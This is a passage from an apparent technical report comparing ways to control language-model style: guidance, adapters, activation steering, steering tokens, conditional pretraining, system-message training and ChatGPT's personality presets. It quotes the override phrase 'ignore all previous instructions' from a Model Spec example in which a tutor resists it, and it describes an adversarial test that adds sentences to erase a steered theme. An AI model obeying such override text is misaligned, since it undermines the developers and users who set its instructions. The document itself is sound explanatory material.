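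But weights don't suit style very well, because a weighted sum treats verbosity as something to maximise or minimise, while most people want a certain length. Suppose there is also a medium answer, with 7.5 for helpfulness and 5.5 for verbosity. As the user lowers the weight on verbosity, the top-scoring answer changes from the long one to the short one, and no weights that favour helpfulness select the medium one. A real model has more possible answers, so the jumps would be smaller, but a weight still can't specify a length.

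Using the weights to shorten answers can also make them less helpful. In the example, the short answer wins despite being less helpful, because the user could only reduce verbosity by giving helpfulness relatively less weight.

### Guidance: exaggerating an instruction

Classifier-free guidance gives a strength to any written instruction and needs no training. It first became common in image generators, where a low setting for "in the style of Van Gogh" gives a picture that hints at the style and a high setting gives one that is unmistakable. For text, the software runs the language model twice for each token, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without, and combines the two sets of probabilities. *DIAL* writes the combination at strength α as

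P_α(token) ∝ P_without(token)^(1−α) × P_with(token)^α

This is the same as P_without × (P_with / P_without)^α. The ratio measures how much more likely the instruction makes a token. When the strength α is 0, the instruction has no effect. At 1 it has its ordinary effect, and higher values exaggerate that effect.

Suppose the instruction is "Keep it short" and the model has just written "Vaccines train your immune system". It can end the sentence with a full stop or continue with "by". The instruction raises the probability of the full stop from 20% to 50% and lowers that of "by" from 80% to 50%. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the full stop and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for "by".

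| Strength | Full stop, before rescaling | "by", before rescaling | Probability of a full stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.2 × 2.5^0.5 = 0.316 | 0.8 × 0.625^0.5 = 0.632 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.25 | 0.8 × 0.625² = 0.3125 | 80% |

At strength 2, the model ends the sentence here four times out of five, more often than with the instruction alone. But guidance amplifies every difference the instruction makes, including any the user didn't want. If "Keep it short" also makes the model a little less likely to add a warning, a higher strength makes the warning even rarer.

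Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, used guidance to strengthen system prompts, with "You are a helpful assistant" as the prompt for comparison. They wanted to overcome the habits of the standard assistant, which can survive an instruction to the contrary. In their example, a model playing a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron as 1,538 degrees Celsius. They had five open models write like people aged 6, 12, 18 and 25, and measured how far the reading level was from the target. On the scale used above, a Qwen 2.5 model with 14 billion parameters missed by 3.4 school grades at strength 1, by 2.1 at strength 2 and by 1.8 at strength 3. (The paper's own scale starts at 0 for an ordinary prompt, so each of its values is one lower.)

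Guidance also made the exact wording of an instruction matter less. Dong and colleagues worded the same set of formatting rules in five ways for a smaller Qwen model. Its accuracy in following them ranged from 57% to 64% with ordinary prompting, depending on the wording, and from 65% to 69% with guidance at strength 2.

Setting the strength too high makes responses worse. On IFEval, a test with rules that a program can check, such as word limits, strength 2 beat the ordinary prompt on all five models, by between 1 and 9 percentage points. At strength 3, four of the five did worse than with the ordinary prompt. The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the vaccine example also includes an odd word with a probability of 0.01% without the instruction and 1% with it. The instruction makes this word 100 times more likely, so strength 2 multiplies its starting probability by 100², which gives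 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, nearly as much as the full stop's 1.25. After rescaling, the odd word has a probability of roughly 40%, although the model never gave it more than 1%, and a few such words can spoil a paragraph.

Guidance also slows text generation, because the model has to compute two sets of probabilities for each token. In tests for *DIAL* with vLLM, a popular program for running language models, guidance cut the amount of text produced per second to 86% of normal when the model handled one request at a time, and to 41% when it handled 256 at once.

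### Training a small adapter to imitate guidance

The method in *DIAL*, whose name stands for "distilled instruction-adherence levels", aims to give the same control without the second run. The researchers leave the language model as it is and attach a small adapter to one layer, about halfway through. On Gemma 2, which has 9 billion parameters, the adapter has 20.6 million. Training goes as follows:

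- The language model gets a request, such as "How do vaccines work?", while the adapter gets the instruction and a strength drawn at random between 0.5 and 2.
- The model writes a response with the adapter switched on.
- For each token of that response, the researchers compute the probabilities that guidance would have given at the same strength.
- They adjust the adapter to bring the model's probabilities closer to those.

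The training data contain only instructions and requests, without example answers or ratings. The adapter also trains on intermediate strengths, whereas most earlier methods used examples that either followed an instruction or did not. The version for themes such as Shakespeare took about four hours to train on a single high-end graphics processor.

The adapter changes the model's hidden state, the list of numbers a layer uses to represent the text so far. For each token, it reads the instruction and the latest hidden states, then chooses a direction and a threshold. If the hidden state already lies far enough along that direction, the adapter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it moves the state just far enough to reach the threshold, and may then shrink it back towards its original size. A higher strength changes the threshold, so the adapter can move the state a long way at one token and not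 at all at the next.

In the theme test, increasing the strength from 0.5 to 2 in 12 steps raised the theme score at every step, from 0.20 to 1.42, while fluency fell from 1.63 to 1.26 out of 2. The model kept 96 to 99% of its normal speed in vLLM, so the adapter avoids most of the slowdown.

A second version, trained on 98,625 varied instructions, comes closer to a style setting. The researchers tested it on seven character traits excluded from its training. They took the traits and the scoring method from *Persona vectors* (2025), a paper by Chen, Arditi and colleagues that Anthropic supported. The table gives results for Gemma 2, on scales from 0 to 100.

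| Strength | Humorous | Apathetic | Impolite | Average of seven traits | Coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 3 | 1 | 0 | 12 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 78 | 3 | 2 | 31 | 96 |
| 1 | 96 | 25 | 64 | 76 | 86 |
| 1.5 | 98 | 63 | 69 | 88 | 79 |
| 2 | 98 | 76 | 72 | 91 | 74 |
| Written instruction, no adapter | 95 | 87 | 79 | 93 | 84 |

Every trait gets stronger as its number rises, but the same number produces very different strengths for different traits. Setting humour to 0.5 already makes the model very funny, while setting apathy to 0.5 makes it hardly apathetic. A product with a slider for each trait would need to calibrate the sliders separately, or the halfway setting for humour would make the model almost as funny as the maximum.

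The written instruction expresses the traits more strongly and more coherently than the adapter does at strength 1.5. So the adapter is useful mainly for the levels in between, which an instruction alone can't reach reliably. The adapter is also worse than written instructions at getting the model to follow exact rules. On IFEval, Gemma 2 satisfied every rule in 54% of prompts with the adapter at strength 2, compared with 73% when the rules were written in the prompt. Using both gave 77%, but on a Qwen model of similar size the combination did slightly worse than the written rules alone.

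The results also depend on the model. On Llama 3.1, 42% of responses degenerated at strength 1 until the researchers limited the model to its 64 most likely tokens. Even then, trait scores averaged 54 at strength 2, compared with 92 for a written instruction. The tests covered models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the leading commercial assistants.

### Adding a style direction to the hidden state

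The adapter computes a new push for every token. A simpler and older approach, activation steering, uses the same push everywhere. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, ran 10,000 harmless requests through a model twice, once with a system prompt for a style such as "poetic" and once without. They recorded the hidden state at the end of each prompt, took the difference between the two runs, and averaged it over all the requests:

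r = average of (h_styled − h_neutral)

Each request appears on both sides of the subtraction, so its topic largely cancels out and what remains is mostly the style. Dividing r by its length gives a direction, r̂. The usual next step is to add a multiple of this direction to the hidden state while the model writes:

h′ = h + α r̂

Xu and Sheng built the direction into the model's parameters instead. In each layer, certain matrices W write their results into the hidden state, and the researchers changed these to

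W′ = W + α r̂ r̂ᵀ W

The added term picks out the part of each result that lies along the style direction. With α at 1.2, the edit makes that part 2.2 times as large and leaves the rest unchanged. Subtracting the term instead, with α at 1, would remove that part. The edited model runs as fast as the original, but a developer who wants another strength has to edit it again.

They tested eight styles on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. GPT-4 judged whether each response had the requested style and rated its overall quality from 1 to 10.

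| Method | Responses in the requested style | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No style requested | 0% | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 99% | 7.62 |
| Direct preference optimization | 82% | 7.71 |
| Edit with α = 1.0 | 45% | 5.23 |
| Edit with the best α for each style | 95% | 7.13 |

Xu and Sheng describe the edit as giving substantially higher adherence than a system prompt, but in their figures the system prompt had higher adherence for single styles. The edit did better at combining two styles, producing the mixture in 92 to 95% of responses, compared with 75% for a system prompt for mixed styles. The edit has little range as a numeric control. The best values of α all lay between 1.1 and 1.4, and setting it to 1.0 lost more than half of the style.

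The edit also works only for broad styles. When the researchers tried to create a botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids, the responses were inconsistent and lacked the expertise that a written prompt brought out. The style disappeared when the model refused a harmful request, because the model gave a short standard refusal. The edit lowered TruthfulQA scores by three to four points.

Other tests of fixed directions have gone worse. On AxBench, a collection of several hundred mostly narrow themes, a direction computed from average differences got an overall score of 0.32 out of 2 on Gemma 2, while a written prompt got 1.05, according to *DIAL*. A tone such as sadness may be easier than a narrow theme to capture in one direction. Chen, Arditi and colleagues call directions for character traits "persona vectors", and their paper covers using them both to monitor and to control a model.

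Pushing the hidden state strongly toward a style damages fluency because the hidden state also carries everything the model needs to continue the text, including the grammar of the sentence and the subject of the conversation. Later layers rescale the hidden state to a standard size before using it, so a large addition shrinks the original content. Suppose the hidden state has a length of 10 and the style direction is at right angles to it. Adding 5 units of style and rescaling leaves the original content at 10/√(10² + 5²), or 89%, of its former size. Adding 20 units leaves it at 45%. The later layers were also not trained on states this unusual, so their output becomes unreliable.

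Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) object in *MetaSteer* that a fixed direction pushes the same way in every context, although a concept may take different forms. They train small additions to the matrices that govern attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to the words before it, so that the effect depends on the text. On AxBench with Gemma 2, this method scored 1.52 overall, compared with 1.24 for written prompts, but the model followed the original request less closely, scoring 1.58 compared with 1.80. Users have no strength setting because the researchers kept the intensity fixed.

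### Separate inputs for the setting

A developer can also represent the setting with a special word in the model's input. In *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) added an artificial word, or steering token, to the vocabulary for each of 15 requirements, such as "answer in Spanish" or "use 10 to 50 words". They trained each token until the model responded to it as it would to the written instruction, without changing the model itself. They also trained a token that means "and", so users could combine requirements.

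On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, the tokens worked as well as written instructions on the kinds of requirement pairs used in training. On pairs that included a new requirement, the model met both requirements 77% of the time with tokens and 72% with instructions. It met three requirements 60% of the time with tokens, 54% with instructions, and 63% with both. Adding directions to the hidden state almost never made the model meet two requirements at once. Each token is either present or absent, so "10 to 50 words" and "50 to 70 words" need separate tokens. Radevski and colleagues tested only requirements that a program can check, so they did not test tone.

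In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) build the control into the model from the start of training. In an ordinary model, instructions and all other text arrive through the same input, so later text can weaken an earlier instruction. Their 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, has a second input for the setting, which the main part of the model can read but not overwrite.

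To train Mancelle-3B, the researchers cut documents into segments of about 256 tokens. They ran each segment through another language model and used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into separate recognisable features, to see which features were present. They grouped the features into 844 units, each with a plain-language description. During pretraining, the second input specified which units would be present or absent in the next segment, and the model learned to use this to predict the text. The researchers also spliced together pieces of different documents, so that the earlier text was a poor guide to what came next and the model had to rely on the second input.

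The method extends the control codes of CTRL by using hundreds of labels that can change within a document. When Mancelle-3B writes freely, it predicts its own units for each new segment. To steer it, a developer blends this prediction with the units for the desired theme, and the theme's share of the blend is the steering strength. The developer can work out the theme's units from examples or write a one-sentence description, which a small trained component translates into units.

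On AxBench themes, steering Mancelle-3B was about as effective as giving written prompts to Qwen 2.5 3B, which had trained on more than 20 times as much text, but Mancelle-3B's responses were lower in quality. Castillo and colleagues also fine-tuned two versions of Pythia, an older open model of similar size, on their steered conversations. The version prompted with a SteerLM-style list of the same units and levels expressed the themes less strongly than Mancelle-3B, while the version prompted with the theme in words expressed them more strongly.

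The separate input mattered most when other text worked against the setting. For each request, the researchers had a program search for added sentences that would make the theme disappear. Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its theme score, the Pythia model trained on worded themes kept 85%, and Qwen with a written prompt kept 26%. A style setting that held up this well should also last through a long conversation, but the tests covered themes rather than tone and mostly used single requests.

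This method requires a new pretraining run. Labelling the text took only 5 to 10% of the computing budget because the researchers trained on the same data almost ten times. Labelling enough fresh text for a single pass would have taken about half as much computing as the pretraining. Mancelle-3B scored 35% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39% for the fine-tuned Pythia and 57% for Qwen. The researchers attribute the gap with Pythia to the repeated data.

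### Precision, cost and access

| Method | Precision | Cost | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward weights in the prompt | Trade-offs among the rewards the developer chose | One fine-tuning project | Model weights |
| Rewarded soups | The same trade-offs | One trained model per reward and a new average for each setting | Model weights |
| Guidance | Any instruction at any strength, with errors when the strength is high | Up to about twice the computing per reply | Probabilities for the next token |
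| DIAL's adapter | Steady increase, but uneven between traits | A few hours of training and 1 to 4% less speed | Hidden states |
| Fixed style direction | Broad styles within a narrow range of strengths | Two runs over 10,000 requests, then nothing per reply | Hidden states or model weights |
| Steering tokens | On or off | Training for each requirement, then a few tokens per reply | The model's input layer |
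| Conditional pretraining | Continuous blending of 844 units | A new model and the labelling of its training text | The whole training process |

People who can only exchange text with a model can't use any of these methods, so users of a commercial assistant depend on the company to build the control. Guidance would be the easiest to add to an existing model because it needs no training, but the company would pay for extra computing on every reply. An adapter or a steering token needs very little extra computing to run, but the published tests are on models with at most 14 billion parameters, so a company would have to repeat them on its own, much larger models.

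## Style set by written instructions

Users who can only exchange text with an assistant can still request a style by typing an instruction such as "Answer briefly, no lists." Unlike a slider for brevity, this requires no new engineering, because the model predicts its reply from the text it receives, which includes the instruction.

### Where the instruction sits

The model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens, with markers around each message showing its source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, lists five sources, or roles. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the product, and user messages from the person typing. The model's replies have the assistant role, and the results of programs such as a web search have the tool role. The term "system prompt" usually covers both system and developer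 messages.

A bank that builds a customer service assistant could put "Use formal English" in the developer message. Every customer would then get formal English, probably without knowing the instruction exists.

ChatGPT users can set a style by writing custom instructions in the settings. These apply to new conversations until the user changes, disables or removes them, according to OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI's *Customizing ChatGPT* (2025) lists narrower places for such instructions: a project, a custom GPT (a version of ChatGPT set up for one purpose), or a single chat. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes custom instructions as a feature of the product, separate from the model. The product stores the instructions and supplies them to the model as text.

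An instruction lasts because the model processes the whole conversation each time it replies. If the user ruled out lists in the first message, that message is still in the input at the twentieth reply. But so are the nineteen earlier replies, and if a few of them contain lists, the model has recent examples to imitate. The separate input in Mancelle-3B was an attempt to keep instructions from losing their effect this way. In ChatGPT, a conversation can also grow too long for the model to process. The software then shortens it, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, so an instruction typed early in the chat could disappear without the user noticing. A custom instruction is safer as long as the product keeps supplying it to the model.

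### Which instruction prevails

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root instructions are rules in the *Model Spec* that nobody can override, and guidelines are defaults that almost anything can override, including hints from the context. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, this order dates from September 2025, and the summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to it.

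The model should first collect every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction or that a later message at the same level has replaced. Quoted text, tool results and the model's own earlier replies have no authority by default. The last row below is an example from the *Model Spec*, and the others apply its rules to invented cases.

| Conflict | Style the user should get |
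| --- | --- |
| The developer requires formal English and the user asks for slang | Formal English |
| Custom instructions rule out lists and the user asks for a bulleted list in the chat | A bulleted list |
| The user asks for one-sentence answers, then for a detailed account of the tides | A detailed account |
| The user pastes in an article containing the line "write in capitals" | No change |
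| The default tone is professional and the user opens with "yooooooooo" | A casual reply |

The second row is based on the assumption that custom instructions carry the user's authority, so a request in the chat is a later message at the same level. This fits OpenAI's advice to use custom instructions for stable preferences and the chat for the current task.

In the third row, it is unclear whether the user wants one-sentence answers again after the account of the tides or has changed their mind about short answers. When the model can't tell, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, which favours going back to one sentence. But it has to judge from a few words whether a request was an exception or a new rule, and it will sometimes be wrong.

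The order also means that users can choose a style only where the developer has left the choice open. In one *Model Spec* example, a developer sets up a maths tutor to give hints instead of solutions. When a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor should keep giving hints. A developer could fix a tone just as firmly. OpenAI gives developers this freedom because it expects products with overly restrictive rules to lose out to competitors.

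OpenAI's rules for changing an assistant's defaults roughly separate style from substance. The assistant can adjust its tone and style without an explicit request, so a user who writes casually gets a casual answer. Its defaults for truthfulness and objectivity change only if somebody explicitly asks. The assistant should therefore not agree with a user who sounds confident about a false claim just because agreement suits the mood of the conversation.

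The October 2025 *Model Spec* makes warmth, professionalism and clear formatting guidelines, but puts its sections on curiosity, optimism, and when to be brief or thorough one level higher. Read strictly, this means a user would have to ask explicitly to change the last three.

These rules describe what OpenAI trains its models to do. The software does not enforce them, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet follow the document fully. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that measure how closely the models follow it.

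### Training models to follow style instructions

If every training example begins with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the prompt doesn't help the model predict how one response will differ from another, so the model doesn't learn to use it. To make system prompts useful, developers have to vary them in training and vary the responses to match.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's work on getting its models to follow system prompts, especially on length, format, tone and persona. Human annotators wrote the prompts, then held conversations with the models and judged how consistently the replies followed them as the conversation went on. In the published example, the assistant is a "helpful and cheerful" meal planner for a family of seven. It has to plan two or three days at a time, three by default, and use up leftovers. Only "cheerful" concerns tone, and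 most of the other instructions concern the task.

Meta used these judgements to train the reward model, and in rejection sampling, SFT and direct preference optimization. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses and the reward model picks the best one for further training. Unlike the pooled ratings described earlier, these judgements were made against a written standard. A rater who dislikes cheerful assistants can still tell which reply is more cheerful when the prompt requires it. The paper's section on steerability gives no figures for the dataset's size or effect.

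A model can follow its system prompt so closely that it has less of a default style. *Hermes 3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a family of models, fine-tuned from Llama 3.1, that are designed to adopt whatever outlook the system prompt implies. With an empty system prompt, the largest model may not behave like a helpful assistant.

### Janus and its 197,000 system messages

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) published a complete method for this kind of training in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*. They had noticed that open models handled unfamiliar system messages poorly, and suspected this was because the models were trained with a single generic message. They therefore built a dataset of varied messages, mostly written by GPT-4 Turbo, and used it to train a model called Janus.

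The researchers started with about 66,000 user requests from public datasets, leaving out those that already stated a preference as a system message would. They wrote 107 descriptions by hand of what somebody might value in a response, under four dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then invented three new sets of values to suit each request, each time using a random selection of these descriptions as examples. It turned each set into a system message, modelled on some of the 50 that the researchers had written, and wrote a response to fit. This produced 196,956 system messages, each with its own response, based on nearly 800,000 different values.

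One request was for a Python function that shows which of two texts is longer. One of its system messages was based on four values: an answer in code, a reader who knows basic programming, several solutions, and attention to ethics. The matching response gave a one-line function and then a more informative version.

Lee and colleagues built preference pairs for direct preference optimization and a reward model from requests that each had three system messages, with a separate response to each message. For a given system message, the preferred response was the one written for it, and the rejected response was one written for either of the other two. The same capable model wrote both, so the rejected response was a competent answer suited to a different person. The responses in these pairs therefore differ mainly in how well they fit the stated preference, whereas in ordinary pairs quality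 and taste vary together.

Only one of the four dimensions is style in the sense of how a response is expressed. Janus also learned to adjust content, because a response for a beginner explains different things from one for an expert.

The researchers trained Janus from Mistral 7B, a small open model. They put the system message and the request in the user's turn, separated only by a line break. Janus could therefore learn to follow a stated preference, but it did not learn from this format whose instruction takes priority when two conflict.

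The evaluation used 315 requests from five existing benchmarks, each paired with three new system messages. Human reviewers discarded 2.5% of these pairs, leaving 921 test cases. Human judges then compared Janus with other models, using a scoring guide for each case. Janus won or tied 75.2% of the time against Mistral's chat model, 72.4% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% against GPT-4. These percentages include ties only when both responses were good, but they still make Janus's lead look larger than it was.

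GPT-4 Turbo also scored the responses from 1 to 5. Janus averaged 4.17, or 4.24 with direct preference optimization, compared with 3.93 for Mistral's chat model, 4.10 for GPT-4 and 4.35 for GPT-4 Turbo itself. GPT-4 Turbo had written the responses used to train Janus, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. Janus's answers were also longer on average than those of Mistral's chat model, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with length corrected for, Janus still had a higher win rate than Mistral's chat model, at 26.9% compared with 17.1%.

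The researchers also trained versions with different combinations of messages and responses. Both tests in the table use a language model as the judge.

| System messages in training | Responses in training | Janus's test (1 to 5) | MT-Bench (up to 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Generally helpful | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| One default message | Generally helpful | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Varied | 4.01 | 7.61 |
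| Varied | Varied | 4.17 | 7.74 |

The models in the last two rows learned from the same kind of varied responses, but only one also received the preferences behind those responses. Adding the preferences raised both scores, including the one for general helpfulness. The SteerLM experiments with labels found an effect in the same direction. But the gains are small, and the table gives no error margins.

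Lee and colleagues also measured how much the wording of the three responses to each request overlapped. The overlap was 0.23 for Janus and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo, on a scale where 1 means identical. Janus's responses therefore changed more with the system message, but this measure can't show whether they changed as instructed. The test scores don't show how well Janus handles style either, because they combine all four dimensions.

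Larger commercial models have since become much better at following instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives results for two public tests. COLLIE tests whether a model can write text that meets several constraints, and MultiChallenge tests whether it makes proper use of earlier messages in a conversation.

| Model | COLLIE | MultiChallenge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 46% |
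| o3 | 98% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 70% |

Both o3 and GPT-5 reason before they answer, so they can check a draft against the rules. Even for these models, carrying information through a conversation was harder than meeting constraints in one piece of text. Neither test measures tone. OpenAI published the scores without the training method, so it's unclear whether training like Janus's produced the improvement.

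OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* rates GPT-6 Astra as better at following instructions than the company's earlier models. It also warns that the model can be more sensitive to instructions in files it can access. An old style rule in a project file may therefore have more effect than its author would expect.

### The verbosity parameter

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 with a parameter called `verbosity`, which lets developers set response length without a written instruction. They can set it to low, medium (the default) or high in each request to the model. If a written instruction conflicts with the parameter, OpenAI gives priority to the instruction. A request for a five-paragraph essay should always produce five paragraphs, although their length may vary with the setting.

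According to an OpenAI help page on response length, the parameter influences the level of detail but sets no hard limit. Developers who need a firm maximum can cap the number of tokens, but this can cut an answer off before it is finished. No parameter sets a minimum length, so developers have to ask for one in the prompt.

OpenAI demonstrated the three levels with the question "Why is the sky blue?", and in this example the parameter changed the substance of the answer as well as its length. The low answer is a single paragraph of about 90 words. The medium answer is hardly longer, but it puts part of the explanation in a list and adds that scattering weakens with roughly the fourth power of the wavelength. The high answer has about 270 words and adds haze, polarised sunglasses and the sky on Mars, but it leaves out the fourth-power rule.

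OpenAI's guides don't explain how the setting reaches the model. In *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user complained that the low setting had no effect on GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched off. According to an unofficial account in the same thread, the software adds a line to the model's input giving the desired verbosity on a scale from 1 to 10, where low is 1, medium is 2 and high is 5. If this is right, the parameter works much like a SteerLM label. The numbers would also fit the example of the sky, where medium was far closer to low than to high.

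The setting was still available in GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026. *Using GPT-5.6* lists the same three levels, now under the name `text.verbosity`. The setting probably still works in GPT-6. OpenAI doesn't mention it in the GPT-6 guide, but writes that GPT-6 supports the existing capabilities of GPT-5.6 and doesn't include verbosity among the parameters it tells developers to remove. For writing style, OpenAI relies on written prompts in the guide.

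### Words compared with fixed attributes

Written instructions let users request styles that nobody listed in advance. The makers of Hermes 3 told their largest model to pay close attention to detail and speak only in Shakespearean prose, then asked how many times the letter "r" occurs in "strawberry". It correctly replied that there was "a trio". Users who can't describe a style can follow OpenAI's suggestion to paste a sample of their own writing into ChatGPT and ask it to match the tone, pacing and structure.

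Written instructions can also set conditions. In a sample prompt for GPT-5.6, OpenAI tells the model to acknowledge the specific issue when a user reports a problem, to reassure only when relevant, and to leave out generic praise. A warmth setting of 6 out of 10 can't specify when to be warm. Another sample prompt tells the model to shorten answers by cutting introductions, repetition and background first, while keeping all required facts and caveats. The low verbosity setting leaves the model to decide what to cut.

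Written instructions are vague about how much of a trait the user wants, as the tests for *DIAL* showed. A user can specify length by writing "under 80 words", but warmth and humour have no common unit.

The effect of an instruction also depends on the model. GPT-5.6 is more concise by default than GPT-5.5, so OpenAI advises developers to check whether "Be concise" now makes answers too brief. A user who put that phrase in custom instructions a year earlier could get shorter answers after an upgrade. The effect of a fixed setting can also change between models, but the company can recalibrate three levels much more easily than every phrase its users have written.

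OpenAI also considers labels such as "friendly" ambiguous and recommends describing the writing choices behind them. Such descriptions can get long. For example, GPT-6 Astra tends to use lists and tables, and OpenAI's suggested prompt for getting plain paragraphs instead is nearly 100 words long. In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, however, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. The gain may not carry over to conversation, but OpenAI recommends stating each instruction once and keeping style guidance only where it meets a product requirement or corrects a measured problem.

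Xie and colleagues point out that methods like Janus's depend on users to state their preferences. Someone who dislikes an assistant's tone may not know which words would change it, and few people will write 100 words on how to use paragraphs and lists. A developer can write and test a detailed style prompt once, then offer it to users as a menu option.

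## Style settings in deployed assistants

OpenAI first let ChatGPT users write their own instructions, then added a menu of preset styles and, later, separate controls for traits such as warmth. The *ChatGPT release notes* give the date of each change.

### From a text box to a menu

OpenAI began testing custom instructions for ChatGPT with paying subscribers on 20 July 2023. It opened them to free users on 9 August, and to users in the European Union and the United Kingdom on 21 August. In January 2025 it redesigned the form to include questions about what traits ChatGPT should have, how it should talk and what rules it should follow. The questions gave users some idea of what to write, but users still had to write the instructions themselves.

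In April 2025, OpenAI offered an irreverent personality called Monday for one month. It added lasting personality presets, which are named bundles of style choices, when it released GPT-5 on 7 August. Users could keep the default or pick Cynic (sarcastic), Robot (direct and emotionless), Listener (warm and laid-back) or Nerd (playful and keen to explain). None of the four worked in voice conversations.

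Eight days later, OpenAI made the default warmer because users had found GPT-5 too reserved and professional. It added small acknowledgements such as "Good question" and reported that its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy. Users who wanted more warmth could already have picked Listener, but OpenAI still changed the style for everyone who hadn't picked one, so the menu hadn't removed the pressure to get the default right.

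GPT-5.1 followed on 12 November with seven presets: Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Cynical and Nerdy. Friendly and Efficient appear to be Listener and Robot under new names, since OpenAI describes them in much the same words. The default style also changed again. In its announcement, OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most-used model, as warmer by default and more conversational.

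In *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo explained why ChatGPT offers a menu of styles. It had more than 800 million users, some of whom wanted neutral, direct answers and others empathy, but most needed both at different times. Simo conceded that eight styles, counting the default, can't suit everyone, but cited OpenAI's research that many people prefer simple, guided choices to many settings. People who want finer control can use custom instructions, which GPT-5.1 was supposed to follow more reliably than earlier models, which might keep using em dashes after a user had told them not to.

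Simo also thought customisation should have a limit. Simo argued that people who could edit a husband's traits might make him always agree with them, and that this would be just as bad an idea for an assistant. The menu has no setting for how readily ChatGPT agrees.

In November OpenAI was also experimenting with finer controls over how concise, warm and easy to scan responses were, and how many emojis they contained. The version it released on 19 December 2025 has four controls, which OpenAI calls characteristics, for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis, but none for conciseness.

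OpenAI's release notes list only one change to the style menu in 2026, up to 30 October. On 17 March the company removed Nerdy and moved its users to the default. On 15 July it raised the limit on custom instructions from 1,500 to 5,000 characters for education users and most paid plans. In September it announced that it would retire custom GPTs, which can store a style, and let users move to plugins, which can also contain reusable instructions.

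### What users can set now

In September 2026, OpenAI's help page on personalities listed seven base styles. Its descriptions cover content as well as tone.

| Base style | Tone | Content OpenAI tells users to expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default | Clear and neutral | Nothing specific |
| Professional | Formal and polished | Jargon from the relevant business field |
| Friendly | Warm and chatty, with light wit | Trade-offs, likely outcomes and an occasional clarifying question |
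| Candid | Direct and encouraging | Risks, gaps and next steps |
| Quirky | Playful | Metaphors, stories and thought experiments |
| Efficient | Concise and plain | The answer first, and occasional references for factual claims |
| Cynical | Sarcastic and dry | Practical help along with the teasing |

Users can then adjust the four characteristics. Each has three levels (more, less and default), as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* reported when they came out. Komando (2026), in *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*, still counted five settings in October 2026, which matches one base style and four characteristics. The number of combinations is therefore

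7 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 567

With Nerdy it was 648.

Many of the 567 combinations of settings probably sound alike. The default style with extra warmth may be hard to tell from Friendly, and asking for fewer emojis changes nothing in a reply that would have had none.

The menu also has no separate control for length. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* mentions brevity as something users can adjust, but none of the four characteristics controls it. This is a large gap, because Zhang and colleagues found that length played a part in more disagreements between raters than formatting, which has its own control. Developers can use the verbosity parameter to adjust length. ChatGPT users can write an instruction or choose Efficient, which makes answers shorter but also makes the tone plainer.

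Humour and formality also come only as part of a preset. A user who wants short answers with jokes can't combine Efficient with Quirky, so they have to describe the mixture in custom instructions.

A user can have only one base style at a time, and since 7 November 2025 a change of preset has applied immediately to all chats, including old ones. This keeps the assistant consistent, but it doesn't suit the people Simo described, who want empathy when they talk about their health and directness when they search for something. Changing the preset before each conversation would be tedious, so these users depend on the model to adapt its tone within the preset, or on instructions in the chat.

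The default style has also kept changing. OpenAI made it more conversational in January 2026 and more measured in February. In March, OpenAI cut back on teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe". In May, it cut back on needless emojis and then on bullet points. If "less" means less than the current default, the same setting can have a different effect after each update, just as the instruction "Be concise" can.

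In October 2026, OpenAI brought GPT-6 to ordinary chats with a feature called Intelligent UI, which can answer with diagrams, comparisons or calculators without the user asking for them. The headers and lists setting controls text formatting, including tables. OpenAI hasn't explained whether turning that setting down also reduces the new visual elements.

### Tone and content in OpenAI's own examples

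OpenAI tells users that "Changing your personality does not change what ChatGPT can or cannot do", and that the safety rules stay the same. The quoted claim is about abilities, but a model that can explain a risk under every preset may still mention it under only some of them. OpenAI's description of the Candid preset leads users to expect this difference.

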